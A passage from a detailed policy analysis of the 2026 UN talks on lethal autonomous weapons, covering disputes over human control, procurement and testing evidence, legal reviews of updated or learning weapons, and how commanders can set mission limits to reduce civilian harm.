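The December 2025 draft has no such sentence, so the chair must have added it in 2026. It was probably in the July draft report, because Türkiye complained about its removal together with the removal of "adequately" from the clause on predictability and reliability, and the ICRC's paper on the July draft describes that clause as requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable and reliable". If the sentence was in the July draft too, then some of the strongest supporters of human control were urging the group to adopt a text that said constant direct control was not required. Neither the ICRC nor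 Human Rights Watch listed such a sentence as something to change. The disagreement over this sentence may therefore have been narrower than the argument about it suggested, since states can demand a stop switch without demanding constant direct control.

The sentence does not seem to have been restored to the text. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its own understanding to the same effect, which it would have had little need to do if the text already included it. No other delegation commented on the statement in the formal meeting, but silence that late is weak evidence of agreement, and one state's reading doesn't bind the others.

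Türkiye had also welcomed the chair's recognition that control may be direct or indirect. That recognition would answer the question the chair had raised in 2025 in favour of those who rely on decisions made before launch. It is less clear whether the adopted report kept it. Presenting that report to the preparatory committee, the chair said it included "a specification of how" people exercise control and judgment, according to the United Nations transcript. Wording about direct and indirect control would fit that description, but so would other wording. On the available evidence, the adopted text does not require constant direct control and probably doesn't disclaim such a requirement either.

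Türkiye's third complaint concerned the rule in 38(c) against a weapon changing its own mission parameters. The chair had deleted the words "while active in an operational context", and Türkiye feared that the rule would now apply throughout the weapon's life. Its delegate said this would affect systems that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves under jamming or cyber attack. The example doesn't quite fit the complaint, because a weapon under jamming is active in an operational context and the rule would have applied to it even before the deletion. The deletion makes more difference on the test range or in the workshop, where engineers may want a system to adjust its own settings.

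Türkiye's statement of 4 September dealt with jamming more directly. It said that the paragraph, by then 36(d), does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. That is a reasonable reading of a rule about changing parameters, but it makes the rule's effect depend heavily on what the person authorised. A commander who approves "defend yourself against any threat" leaves the machine nearly all the decisions the rule was meant to reserve for humans.

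#### Control before judgment

Delegations also argued about word order. The July draft referred to human judgment and control, but by September the phrase was "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. The difference matters because software can also control a weapon. For example, a boundary programmed into the weapon's navigation system keeps it inside an area even when no one is watching.

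The United Kingdom preferred the new order, arguing that people exercise judgment while states put in place "measures of control over their systems". According to a UN transcript of the debate, Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The African Group wanted human judgment to precede and inform control, so that decisions on force stay subject to meaningful human involvement. A programmed boundary would fit both the British and African descriptions if a person had chosen it with the particular attack in mind, but one set at the factory would fit the African description poorly.

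The machine transcripts have to be read carefully on this point. In the preparatory committee's transcript, the chair appears to describe a requirement of "controlling human judgment", but the British and Greek statements show that he almost certainly said "control and human judgment".

### What the group cut before adopting the report

The revised draft of 3 September still contained a paragraph on predictability, reliability and related qualities. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of IHL, but said that many others considered the paragraph very important. The chair added explanations, hoping to satisfy both groups.

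Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the UN text removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to design and development, and to ethical considerations. According to the report, the final version also narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate gave a broadly similar account, telling the preparatory committee that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

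Some lifecycle measures remained. The chair told the same committee that the report contains risk-mitigation measures for various stages of the life cycle, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch itself credits the report for affirming the need for human control and judgment and for restricting systems that cannot comply with the law.

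Still, the cuts weaken lifecycle control more than real-time control. An operator with a good link and enough time can sometimes catch an unpredictable weapon before it does harm. A planner who launches a drone with no link can rely only on evidence of how it behaves, and the group removed the wording that called for such evidence. The adopted text therefore leaves room for control exercised in advance but calls for less of the work that would make it credible. A state could fill this gap by requiring measured reliability in its own rules.

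### Why governments disagree

The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough. A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, names both among the opponents of new binding instruments. It also gives in den Bosch's account of the opposing argument: IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not machines, and some governments think this leaves gaps in accountability that new rules should close.

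Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but told the preparatory committee that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. It sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. On that view, a Russian commander could satisfy the requirement for human control with a stop switch or a set of coordinates, and no other government would have grounds to object. Austria took the opposite view, warning that a myriad of national interpretations would undermine the law.

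The American position depends on when people make their decisions. On 31 August the US delegate distinguished the characteristics of a target from the criteria that determine whether a system engages it, and said that the people who program the weapon set those criteria. He was making a point about drafting, but it also implies that people make a decision about targets well before the attack. Israel's argument about who determines the target, made in the debate on paragraph 25, supports a similar conclusion.

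China has proposed a narrow ban. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: lethality, the absence of human intervention throughout the task, the impossibility of terminating the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and the capacity to evolve by learning beyond what people expect. A state that read the ban as covering only weapons with all five could still use a weapon whose only listed characteristic was that it could not be stopped. After the 2026 report, China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone.

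Ukraine has more recent experience of these weapons than most governments at the talks, and it asked for rules that fit "realistic scenarios". Its delegate said that judgment and control are not absolute but serve compliance with IHL and the protection of civilians, and that an instrument will work only if states are ready to accept it. Ukraine has a reason to resist a universal rule requiring real-time control, because under enemy jamming such a rule could amount to a ban on using the weapon. Even so, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol in November.

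The largest group at the final session wanted to start negotiating from the June text. Brazil spoke for its 39 parties, including France, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and Switzerland, and valued the measures because they make judgment and control operational. Canada, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and the United States were not among them. The African Group also wanted measures across the life cycle, but it asked for states to be free to acquire the technologies they need for legitimate defence.

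Governments seeking flexibility use the word "lifecycle", but so do governments seeking binding rules. At the March session, several states pressed for binding language that would require context-appropriate human judgment and control throughout a weapon's life, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. These states treat duties at earlier stages as additions to the duty of control during use, whereas a government that cites its testing programme to explain why nobody could stop a weapon is treating the earlier stages as a substitute for that duty.

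The ICRC and Human Rights Watch accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted a future treaty to go further, above all by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. Soldiers may be wounded or surrendering when the weapon finds them, and a target profile that matches a person with a rifle does not show whether that is the case. The ICRC also fears that armed groups would acquire these weapons and that police forces would use them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary. Under this prohibition, the timing of human control would not matter, because the weapon would be unlawful even with an operator watching it. The July draft contained no such ban, which the Holy See and Sri Lanka argued for on the opening day.

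### American and British policy

The UN text has no legal force, and most crews operate under national rules. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require that anyone be able to intervene after launch.

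The directive does ask for limits much like those in the UN draft. A weapon should complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it should end the engagement or seek further input from an operator before continuing. A drone without a communications link can only end the engagement, so under the directive its designers have to give it a reliable way to detect that it has reached its limits.

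The directive's strongest safeguard is that senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review when they defend crewed ships or bases against attacks whose speed or number could overwhelm the defenders. The exemption encourages real-time supervision without requiring it, by making approval easier. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

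In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The memo left the standard of human judgment in Directive 3000.09 unchanged, but it created a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute and directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The directive's senior reviews are departmental policy, so the board appears able to waive them, although the memo did not single them out. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution come from law, and the memo does not change them. Someone assessing an American weapon fielded after January 2026 would therefore need to see the approval or the waiver, because the directive alone does not show that a review took place.

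The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement may be real-time human supervision or control exercised by setting the system's operational parameters. Few governments have stated the choice so openly. The second option is lifecycle control, of the kind a planner exercises over a drone with no communications link, and the United Kingdom treats it as a full alternative to supervision in a suitable context.

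The paper does not specify which contexts are suitable. A British officer could learn from it that both methods are available, but would have to check the rules of engagement or the weapon's instructions to find out whether a supervisor is required over a town. The American directive also leaves this unspecified, but it requires named officials to sign off.

### The votes and the November conference

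Support for negotiations grew through the summer of 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session, the count was 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

In October, 163 states voted to call for negotiations in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. The vote had political weight, but it could not instruct the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

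The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. In its more modest recommendations, the GGE invited the conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

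The talks ran through the final night and ended on the morning of 21 November. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua, citing the Guardian and the Associated Press. Russia dragged out the negotiations to prevent tighter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules either. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

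The new mandate runs to 2028 and does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

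The difference between "develop" and "negotiate" may matter little if the experts produce a text that reads like a protocol. But they will again need consensus, so the governments that rejected "negotiate" in November can block a binding instrument in 2028.

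## Control before the weapon is fielded

A commander who launches a drone with no communications link depends on decisions that engineers, procurement officials, testers and lawyers made months or years earlier. Each group should record its decisions so that the commander, or a later investigator, can check them.

| Stage | Who decides | What the decision settles | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
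| Intended use | Military staff who write the requirement | The targets, places and conditions that everyone else designs and tests for | A dated statement of permitted and excluded uses |
| Training data and target profile | Engineers, often the supplier's | Which objects the weapon will treat as targets | Sources of the data, known gaps, chosen thresholds |
| Procurement | Officials and the supplier | Whether the weapon has a link, who may change its software, what the supplier must prove | The contract and the acceptance criteria |
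| Testing | A test authority, preferably independent of the supplier | The error rates that anyone can honestly claim | Every trial, with its conditions, result and software version |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Whether the armed forces may use the weapon, and under what restrictions | The written opinion and the evidence behind it |
| Operator training | The armed service | What crews and planners know about the weapon's failures | Who trained, when, and on which version |
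| Approval | Senior officials | Whether the weapon enters service | A signed approval that names the version and its conditions |

### Stating the use and describing the target

A requirement that a weapon "attack air-defence radars" is too loose. If it instead specifies two types of radar, on open ground, without snow and away from roads, engineers know what to build and testers know what to check. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that officials should first ask whether they need AI for the task at all, and whether their forces could realistically use it within the law. Canada's defence department helped pay for the study and, according to SIPRI, co-hosted an event on it at the GGE in March 2026.

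Engineers then collect examples from which the software learns to recognise a target. If most of the pictures show radars on cleared ground, the software may rely on the cleared ground to identify them, and nobody will notice until the drone mistakes a building site for a radar. Goussac and Boulanin point out that such bias is hard to find because the data sets are large and the resulting system is opaque.

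Engineers also set a threshold for how closely an object must match the target profile before the drone attacks. With a lower threshold, the drone finds more radars but also attacks more things that are not radars. Even a drone that mistakes only one lorry in a thousand for a radar will target about two lorries if it flies over a road with 2,000 of them. The threshold affects the risk to civilians, so military staff should approve it even if a supplier's engineer proposes it.

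### Procurement terms

During procurement, officials specify how people and the weapon will interact (SIPRI, 2026). If they don't ask for a communications link on a drone, no commander will be able to supervise it later.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that officials write requirements that testers can check and a contract can enforce, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. For the radar-hunting drone, a contract could require the supplier to demonstrate a stated error rate, admit government testers, and hand over the documents lawyers need for their review. It could also forbid the supplier from installing any update the government has not accepted. That clause matters most when a government buys "AI as a service", where the supplier keeps updating the product after delivery.

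The government also needs its own way to check the supplier's claims. In November 2025 the British Ministry of Defence launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. American guidance from 2022 calls for standard contract language on independent testing and performance monitoring.

Governments are also trying to buy faster. The American Replicator initiative of August 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how the Pentagon's rules on testing and approval would work on that timetable. The United Kingdom now allows at most three years for digital programmes and prefers to field a basic version early and improve it with experience. This approach suits software, but the first crews use the version with the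 least evidence about how it performs.

Price is a further problem in Canada. The CDA Institute's *The Strategic and Operational Role of Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop supported by the defence department criticised the military's "lowest price" purchasing. They agreed that Canada should take part in research, deployment and retraining instead of only buying finished products, but disagreed about how far to streamline safety and validation standards. A bid that includes access to training data and independent trials will probably cost more. If a cheaper bid without them wins, Canada will have little control over the earliest stages of the weapon's lifecycle.

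### What a clean test record proves

Older military equipment is fairly easy to test because the same inputs produce the same outputs. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software will behave as specified, but Goussac and Boulanin explain that such proofs are hard to apply to machine learning. Testers therefore rely mainly on simulations and operational trials, which reveal only some of the ways a system may fail.

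Suppose testers fly the drone 300 times and it never attacks the wrong object. Its failure rate may still be above zero, since a rare fault might not have shown up. If the drone fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

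The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the testers can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a series less than one time in twenty. To claim 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A careful commander has to plan for the upper bound, though the true failure rate may be far lower. At a failure rate of 1%, a force that launches 200 drones should expect about two wrong attacks and has an 87% chance of at least one.

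The runs can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the testers flew ten runs at each of thirty sites, and the drone tends to succeed on all ten runs at a site or fail on all ten, they have closer to thirty independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. If only 60 of the 300 runs included a lorry, the bound on mistaking a lorry for a radar is about 5%. And if engineers changed the software after run 150, the new version has only 150 clean runs.

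These numbers are hard to reconcile with fast procurement. A team that manages ten independent flights a week needs thirty weeks to complete its 300. According to the CDA Institute, uncrewed systems in Ukraine advance by a generation about every six months, so the next version would arrive about four weeks before the team finished.

### When conditions change

The 3/*n* bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Trials in a desert don't bound the failure rate in a forest, where branches hide part of a radar's outline, or in snow, which changes the radar's outline and heat pattern. An updated drone may fail on objects that the old version recognised, so the old trials no longer bound its failure rate.

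Enemy deception is worse because the enemy chooses what the drone will see. If a decoy that fools the software turned up by chance in one flight in a thousand, it would hardly matter, but an enemy who finds a decoy that works will build more of them.

Even a small share of untested conditions can make the bound almost useless. Suppose 90% of the drone's flights are over bare ground, as in the trials, and 10% are over snow, which nobody tested. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate over bare ground but no bound on the rate over snow. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The drone probably fails much less often than that, but the trials don't show it.

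There seem to be no public measurements of how much a fielded autonomous weapon's recognition worsens outside its test conditions. Goussac and Boulanin report that in Ukraine, an operational advantage gained from AI can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. This evidence is indirect because it concerns military advantage, not recognition errors, but it suggests that a test result may be a poor guide a few months later.

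Simulation makes thousands of runs practical, and on 2 September 2026 delegations at the GGE on LAWS discussed how closely it must resemble combat. In December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed to call for "realistic simulations" in operational environments, but the text no longer included the word "realistic". According to the United Nations transcript, Australia and Mexico wanted it back, and Ukraine's delegate said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The ICRC suggested a reference to representativeness, which Singapore and Panama supported and Mexico could also accept.

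Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments. It warned that the draft would otherwise allow tests in a narrow range of settings. The United Kingdom wanted the draft to call for simulations only "when necessary", since testers might establish performance in other ways. Spain preferred that the draft mention testing and evaluation without further detail.

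For anyone relying on the 3/*n* bound, "representative" is a more useful standard for a simulation than "realistic". A simulation can reproduce a hillside accurately but show it in the same sunny conditions in all 300 runs. To be representative, the runs must include night, rain, decoys and civilian traffic about as often as real missions do. The simulation also has to be realistic, because a simulated camera without glare won't reveal the errors that glare causes.

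### The legal review

Government lawyers use the test results in the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", so they can restrict how the weapon is used as well as accept or reject it. For example, they could clear the drone for a stretch of empty coast and forbid its use near airports, where civilian radars operate.

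The Utrecht delegate told the GGE that most states have a legal duty to conduct such reviews, while Goussac and Boulanin write that only a limited number have that duty. The delegate's claim is more accurate, since the protocol has more than 170 parties. Far fewer states are known to carry out reviews, but there is no reliable count because the protocol does not require states to report them. Ukraine's delegate said that some parties lack review procedures, while some states outside the protocol have effective ones.

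The UN text adopted in September 2026 may not change this much. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, put on record that the text creates no new obligations, including on legal reviews. On that reading, a state with no duty to review weapons could accept the text and still review none. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, had called for making the section on reviews, testing and training legally binding.

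Machine learning makes the lawyers' work harder, partly because the protocol does not define "new" or "weapon". If a supplier retrains the recognition software every month, it is unclear when the drone becomes a new weapon. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon. The lawyers also cannot read the target profile from a trained model as they could from a written list of features, so their opinion can be no more reliable than the tests.

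Lawyers have approved weapons without seeing exactly how they work. Participants in the Canadian workshop cited the Harpoon anti-ship missile, which Canada has used since the 1980s and which finds its target with its own radar after launch. The radar seeker contains proprietary technology, but Canada accepted the missile after rigorous testing and set rules for its release. The Harpoon is a good precedent for relying on tests when the inner workings are secret, but a weaker one for software that changes every few months, because each change reduces the value of earlier test results.

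Ukraine faces this problem on a large scale. Its military units can buy directly from an online market run by the state initiative Brave1, which lists over 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin note that few details of the process are public. Reviewing every product once may be manageable, but reviewing every update as well would take far more lawyers and testers.

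### Reopening the review after a change

The GGE also debated when a modified weapon needs another legal review. The December 2025 draft called for further review of changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September, the draft had replaced "significant" with "substantial", which Belgium, Mexico and others disliked. The United Kingdom preferred "material" because reviewers are more familiar with that standard, and the chair adopted the word the next day.

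Some delegations wanted to remove the provision on modifications or merge it with the one on new weapons. Ukraine's delegate objected that the two cover different things and called the provision on modifications an important safeguard. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep it. Utrecht University proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, so they could reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. Without such logs, reviewers might never learn that an update had changed the weapon's behaviour in the field.

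Engineers cannot tell from these adjectives whether an update needs legal review. A one-line change to the drone's threshold could alter hundreds of engagements, while a complete rewrite of its map display might alter none. Only testing reveals what a change does, so an update has to be tested before anyone decides whether to review it.

A workable rule would be to repeat a standard set of trials after every change to the sensors, the recognition software or the target profile. Lawyers would review the weapon again if the results changed by more than a margin set beforehand, or if the armed forces wanted to use it in a new way. The testers should keep some of the trials secret from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the software to pass them.

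### Weapons that keep learning

Most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from a fixed set of data and then stay the same until engineers retrain them. A system with continual learning keeps updating itself from new data after deployment. Data from the drone's sensors would adjust the numbers in its software that determine what it recognises. After a month in different valleys, two initially identical drones could behave differently, and neither would exactly match the version that testers and lawyers had assessed.

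An enemy could exploit this if the drone treats a strike as a success whenever the radar signal stops. The enemy could fit cheap transmitters to lorries and let the drone destroy a few, which might teach it that lorries are radars. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, warns that an adversary could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to create weaknesses in how a system adapts. She argues that certification means less for a weapon that keeps learning, because it shows only how the system performed under specified conditions at one time.

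Areej offers arguments but no measurements. She proposes human control across the lifecycle, with limits on where and when adaptive weapons operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to intervene and to deactivate or reassess the weapons. This version of lifecycle control includes some real-time control, so a drone with no communications link to its operator could not meet its requirements in flight.

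Freezing the software before launch is safer for such a drone. The drone can still collect data, which engineers can use to retrain the software on the ground before testing it as a new version. The UN rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters also supports this approach, but it may not cover every case. Continual learning could change which objects the drone recognises as radars without changing the word "radars" in its orders.

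### Training and approval

An operator cannot correct a drone in flight if it has no link, so the people who plan its missions need training most. They have to know that the 1% bound comes from trials over bare ground and that nobody has measured the drone over snow. The GGE on LAWS draft called for training for both operators and the chain of command, and at the September session the United Kingdom asked for particular mention of operators.

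Good training covers the weapon's failures. Trainers can show crews the lorries that the software mistook for radars and let them work out what the two had in common. A crew that has only watched the drone succeed is more likely to develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. What a crew has learned about the software may also be wrong after an update.

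Approval is the last chance to keep an unsuitable weapon out of service. The official who signs should have the statement of use, the test results and the legal opinion together, because problems often arise from inconsistencies between them. For example, the lawyers may have cleared the drone for open ground, while the statement of use includes villages. The approval should lapse when the software changes, unless someone has recorded why the change does not matter.

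Used well, these stages can keep the armed forces from adopting a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, and can give commanders error rates for stated conditions. They can't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because that depends on what is near the target at the time.

### Signs that early control has failed

An investigator, or an officer about to take over a weapon, should look for the following signs:

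- The software is newer than the last legal review, and nobody recorded why the update needed none.
- The supplier ran all the trials or decided which results the government would see.
- The test report gives an accuracy figure but not the number of trials, their conditions or what counted as a failure.
- Every trial took place at one site or in one season, while the approval allows use anywhere and all year.
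- The testers went on adding to the same count of clean runs after engineers had changed the software.
- The contract lets the supplier install updates without the government's acceptance.
- The crew trained on an earlier version or has never seen the weapon make a mistake.
- After a wrong attack, nobody can establish which version of the software the weapon was running.

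## Setting the limits of a mission

Unlike the engineers, testers and lawyers who worked on the weapon earlier, the commander who plans a mission knows where and when it will be used, and can find out who is likely to be there. If the weapon has no communications link, the limits the commander sets are the last human decisions about the attack. Of all the stages of lifecycle control, this one comes closest to replacing a person who could act when the weapon uses force.

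### The last decisions before activation

The commander of the radar-hunting drone must decide what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The commander must also estimate how many civilians will be in the area and decide when the drone has to abort or disarm itself.

The drone's software may have target profiles for four types of radar, but the commander can switch off three of them if only one type has appeared in the sector. Each active profile is another way for the drone to make a mistake, and some profiles are riskier than others. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that responds to the utility trucks used by enemy soldiers may well attack civilians fleeing in similar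 trucks.

A boundary in the navigation software keeps the drone inside its area, and planners can mark places within the boundary that it may not strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), gives schools and hospitals as examples. This kind of no-strike list protects buildings but not an ambulance on the road.

The limits on a mission's duration and number of engagements can easily be left at whatever the hardware allows. A drone that can fly for six hours need not search for all six. A drone with one warhead can make only one strike, but a unit that launches forty of them has authorised forty strikes, so the limit should cover the whole launch. States set a similar numerical limit in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if, among other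 conditions, each submunition seeks a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

The commander needs at least a rough count of civilian traffic at the time of the mission, since a road that is empty at dawn may be full on market day. Commanders can sometimes reduce the number of civilians by declaring exclusion zones at sea or putting up barriers and warnings on land. But Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warning signs around landmines failed to reduce the risk to civilians, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

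The drone should also stop searching when it crosses its boundary, runs out of time, malfunctions or can no longer determine its position. It can then return, disarm or destroy itself, preferably away from houses. A 1907 convention already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users had lost control of them. But the ICRC argues that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

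### What the ICRC recommends

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against persons. For all others, it proposed a combination of limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the circumstances of use, for example by keeping the weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. It also called for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

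The stated purpose of the limits on duration, area and scale was to enable human judgment and control "in relation to a specific attack". A commander who copies the same limits into every order would satisfy the list without achieving that purpose.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably follow the ICRC's lead. He expected the debate to turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". As he expected, the GGE later argued over the terms "control" and "adequately predictable".

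The ICRC set out its position in more detail in October 2025. It now named the number of engagements as part of scale, and it added an exception to the demand for supervision in its 2021 list. People should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it "to the maximum extent feasible", and where this is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

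So one of the strictest participants in the debate does not insist on real-time control in every case. But a drone without a link to its operator would have to attack only military objectives by nature, in a small area, for a short time and a few times at most, with no civilians present. A commander could meet those conditions on an empty coast, but near a town the presence of civilians would usually rule the mission out.

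The ICRC holds that users must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", over the whole area and period in which it operates. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC believes nobody can do this without strict limits, because the number of possible outcomes would otherwise be too large. Lawyers disagree about whether even a well-informed judgment in advance satisfies the law.

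This reasoning also explains why the ICRC wants a ban on weapons that target people, not just tighter limits on them. A time limit helps against slow changes, such as a truck passing from soldiers to civilians. But a soldier who surrenders or is hurt becomes a protected person within seconds, so even a five-minute mission is too long. Designers also could not easily program the weapon to recognise surrender, because even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC cites research finding that Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

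In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated its proposal for two bans and a set of limits, and said that the GGE chair's rolling text offered a robust framework for a binding treaty. That month its president and the UN secretary-general wrote in a joint appeal, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," meaning machines autonomously targeting humans (Al-Monitor, 2026). An ICRC official said that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons in broader environments, and that this increased the danger to civilians.

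### When limits can stand in for supervision

Boulanin and colleagues divide control over a weapon's use into three kinds. People can restrict the weapon by limiting its targets, area and time of operation and by adding fail-safes. They can control the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most foreseeable missions need all three, but that planners can rely more on one where another is weak.

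They doubt that restrictions on the weapon alone could be enough in most combat, because the surroundings change too much. But they accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances, if the weapon attacks only objects and the other controls make it sufficiently certain that it will not endanger protected people. They give warships and incoming missiles as examples of targets whose status a commander can rely on. A bridge is different, because whether it is a lawful target depends on how the enemy is using it.

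To judge whether a place allows such an exception, a commander would look at how predictable it is, how well people can observe it during the mission, whether they can keep civilians out, and what the enemy can do to interfere. Interference affects the other controls because, if the enemy can jam the link, the commander may lose supervision halfway through. The limits therefore have to be strict enough from the start for an unsupervised mission.

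The report also warns that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use". A government therefore could not defend a badly planned strike by pointing to its testing programme. Control measures at the point of use seem to include limits that a commander sets for one attack, but not limits programmed at the factory for all attacks. This supports lifecycle control only in a demanding form, in which the last stage before launch matters most.

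These conclusions rest on legal analysis, a review of existing weapons and a two-day workshop in 2019, where experts worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They are informed judgments about which controls a mission needs and do not include measurements of how well any combination of controls protected civilians.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter the drone's search area at a rate of 3 per square kilometre per hour, and that the drone mistakes 2% of them for radars. If *r* is the rate of entry, *A* the area, *T* the time and *p* the share of vehicles that the drone mistakes, the expected number of errors is:

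*E* = *r* × *A* × *T* × *p*

Over 4 km² and 2 hours, 24 vehicles enter, so *E* is 24 × 0.02, or 0.48. If vehicles arrive at random and the errors are independent, the chance of no error is e^(−*E*), and the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−*E*) = 1 − e^(−0.48) ≈ 38%

Over 1 km² and 15 minutes, the expected number of vehicles is 0.75 and the chance of an error falls to about 1.5%. The table adds three variations on these missions.

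| Mission | Area | Time | Civilian vehicles | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 km² | 2 hours | 24 | 0.48 | 38% |
| Small | 1 km² | 15 minutes | 0.75 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Large, but the drone mistakes 5% of vehicles | 4 km² | 2 hours | 24 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Small, but a column of 200 vehicles arrives | 1 km² | 15 minutes | about 200 | 4 | 98% |
| Empty coast, with 0.01 vehicles per km² per hour | 400 km² | 6 hours | 24 | 0.48 | 38% |

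A commander can also choose an acceptable risk first and calculate the mission's limits from it. At the original traffic and error rates, the drone could search one square kilometre for about ten minutes before the chance of an error reached 1%.

The small mission is safer mainly because the drone does less searching. Its search area multiplied by its duration is 1/32 that of the large mission, so 32 small missions in similar places would together have the same 0.48 expected errors. Dividing a large search into small ones does not reduce the expected errors unless planners reassess the situation before each flight, or use what they know to choose places and times with less traffic.

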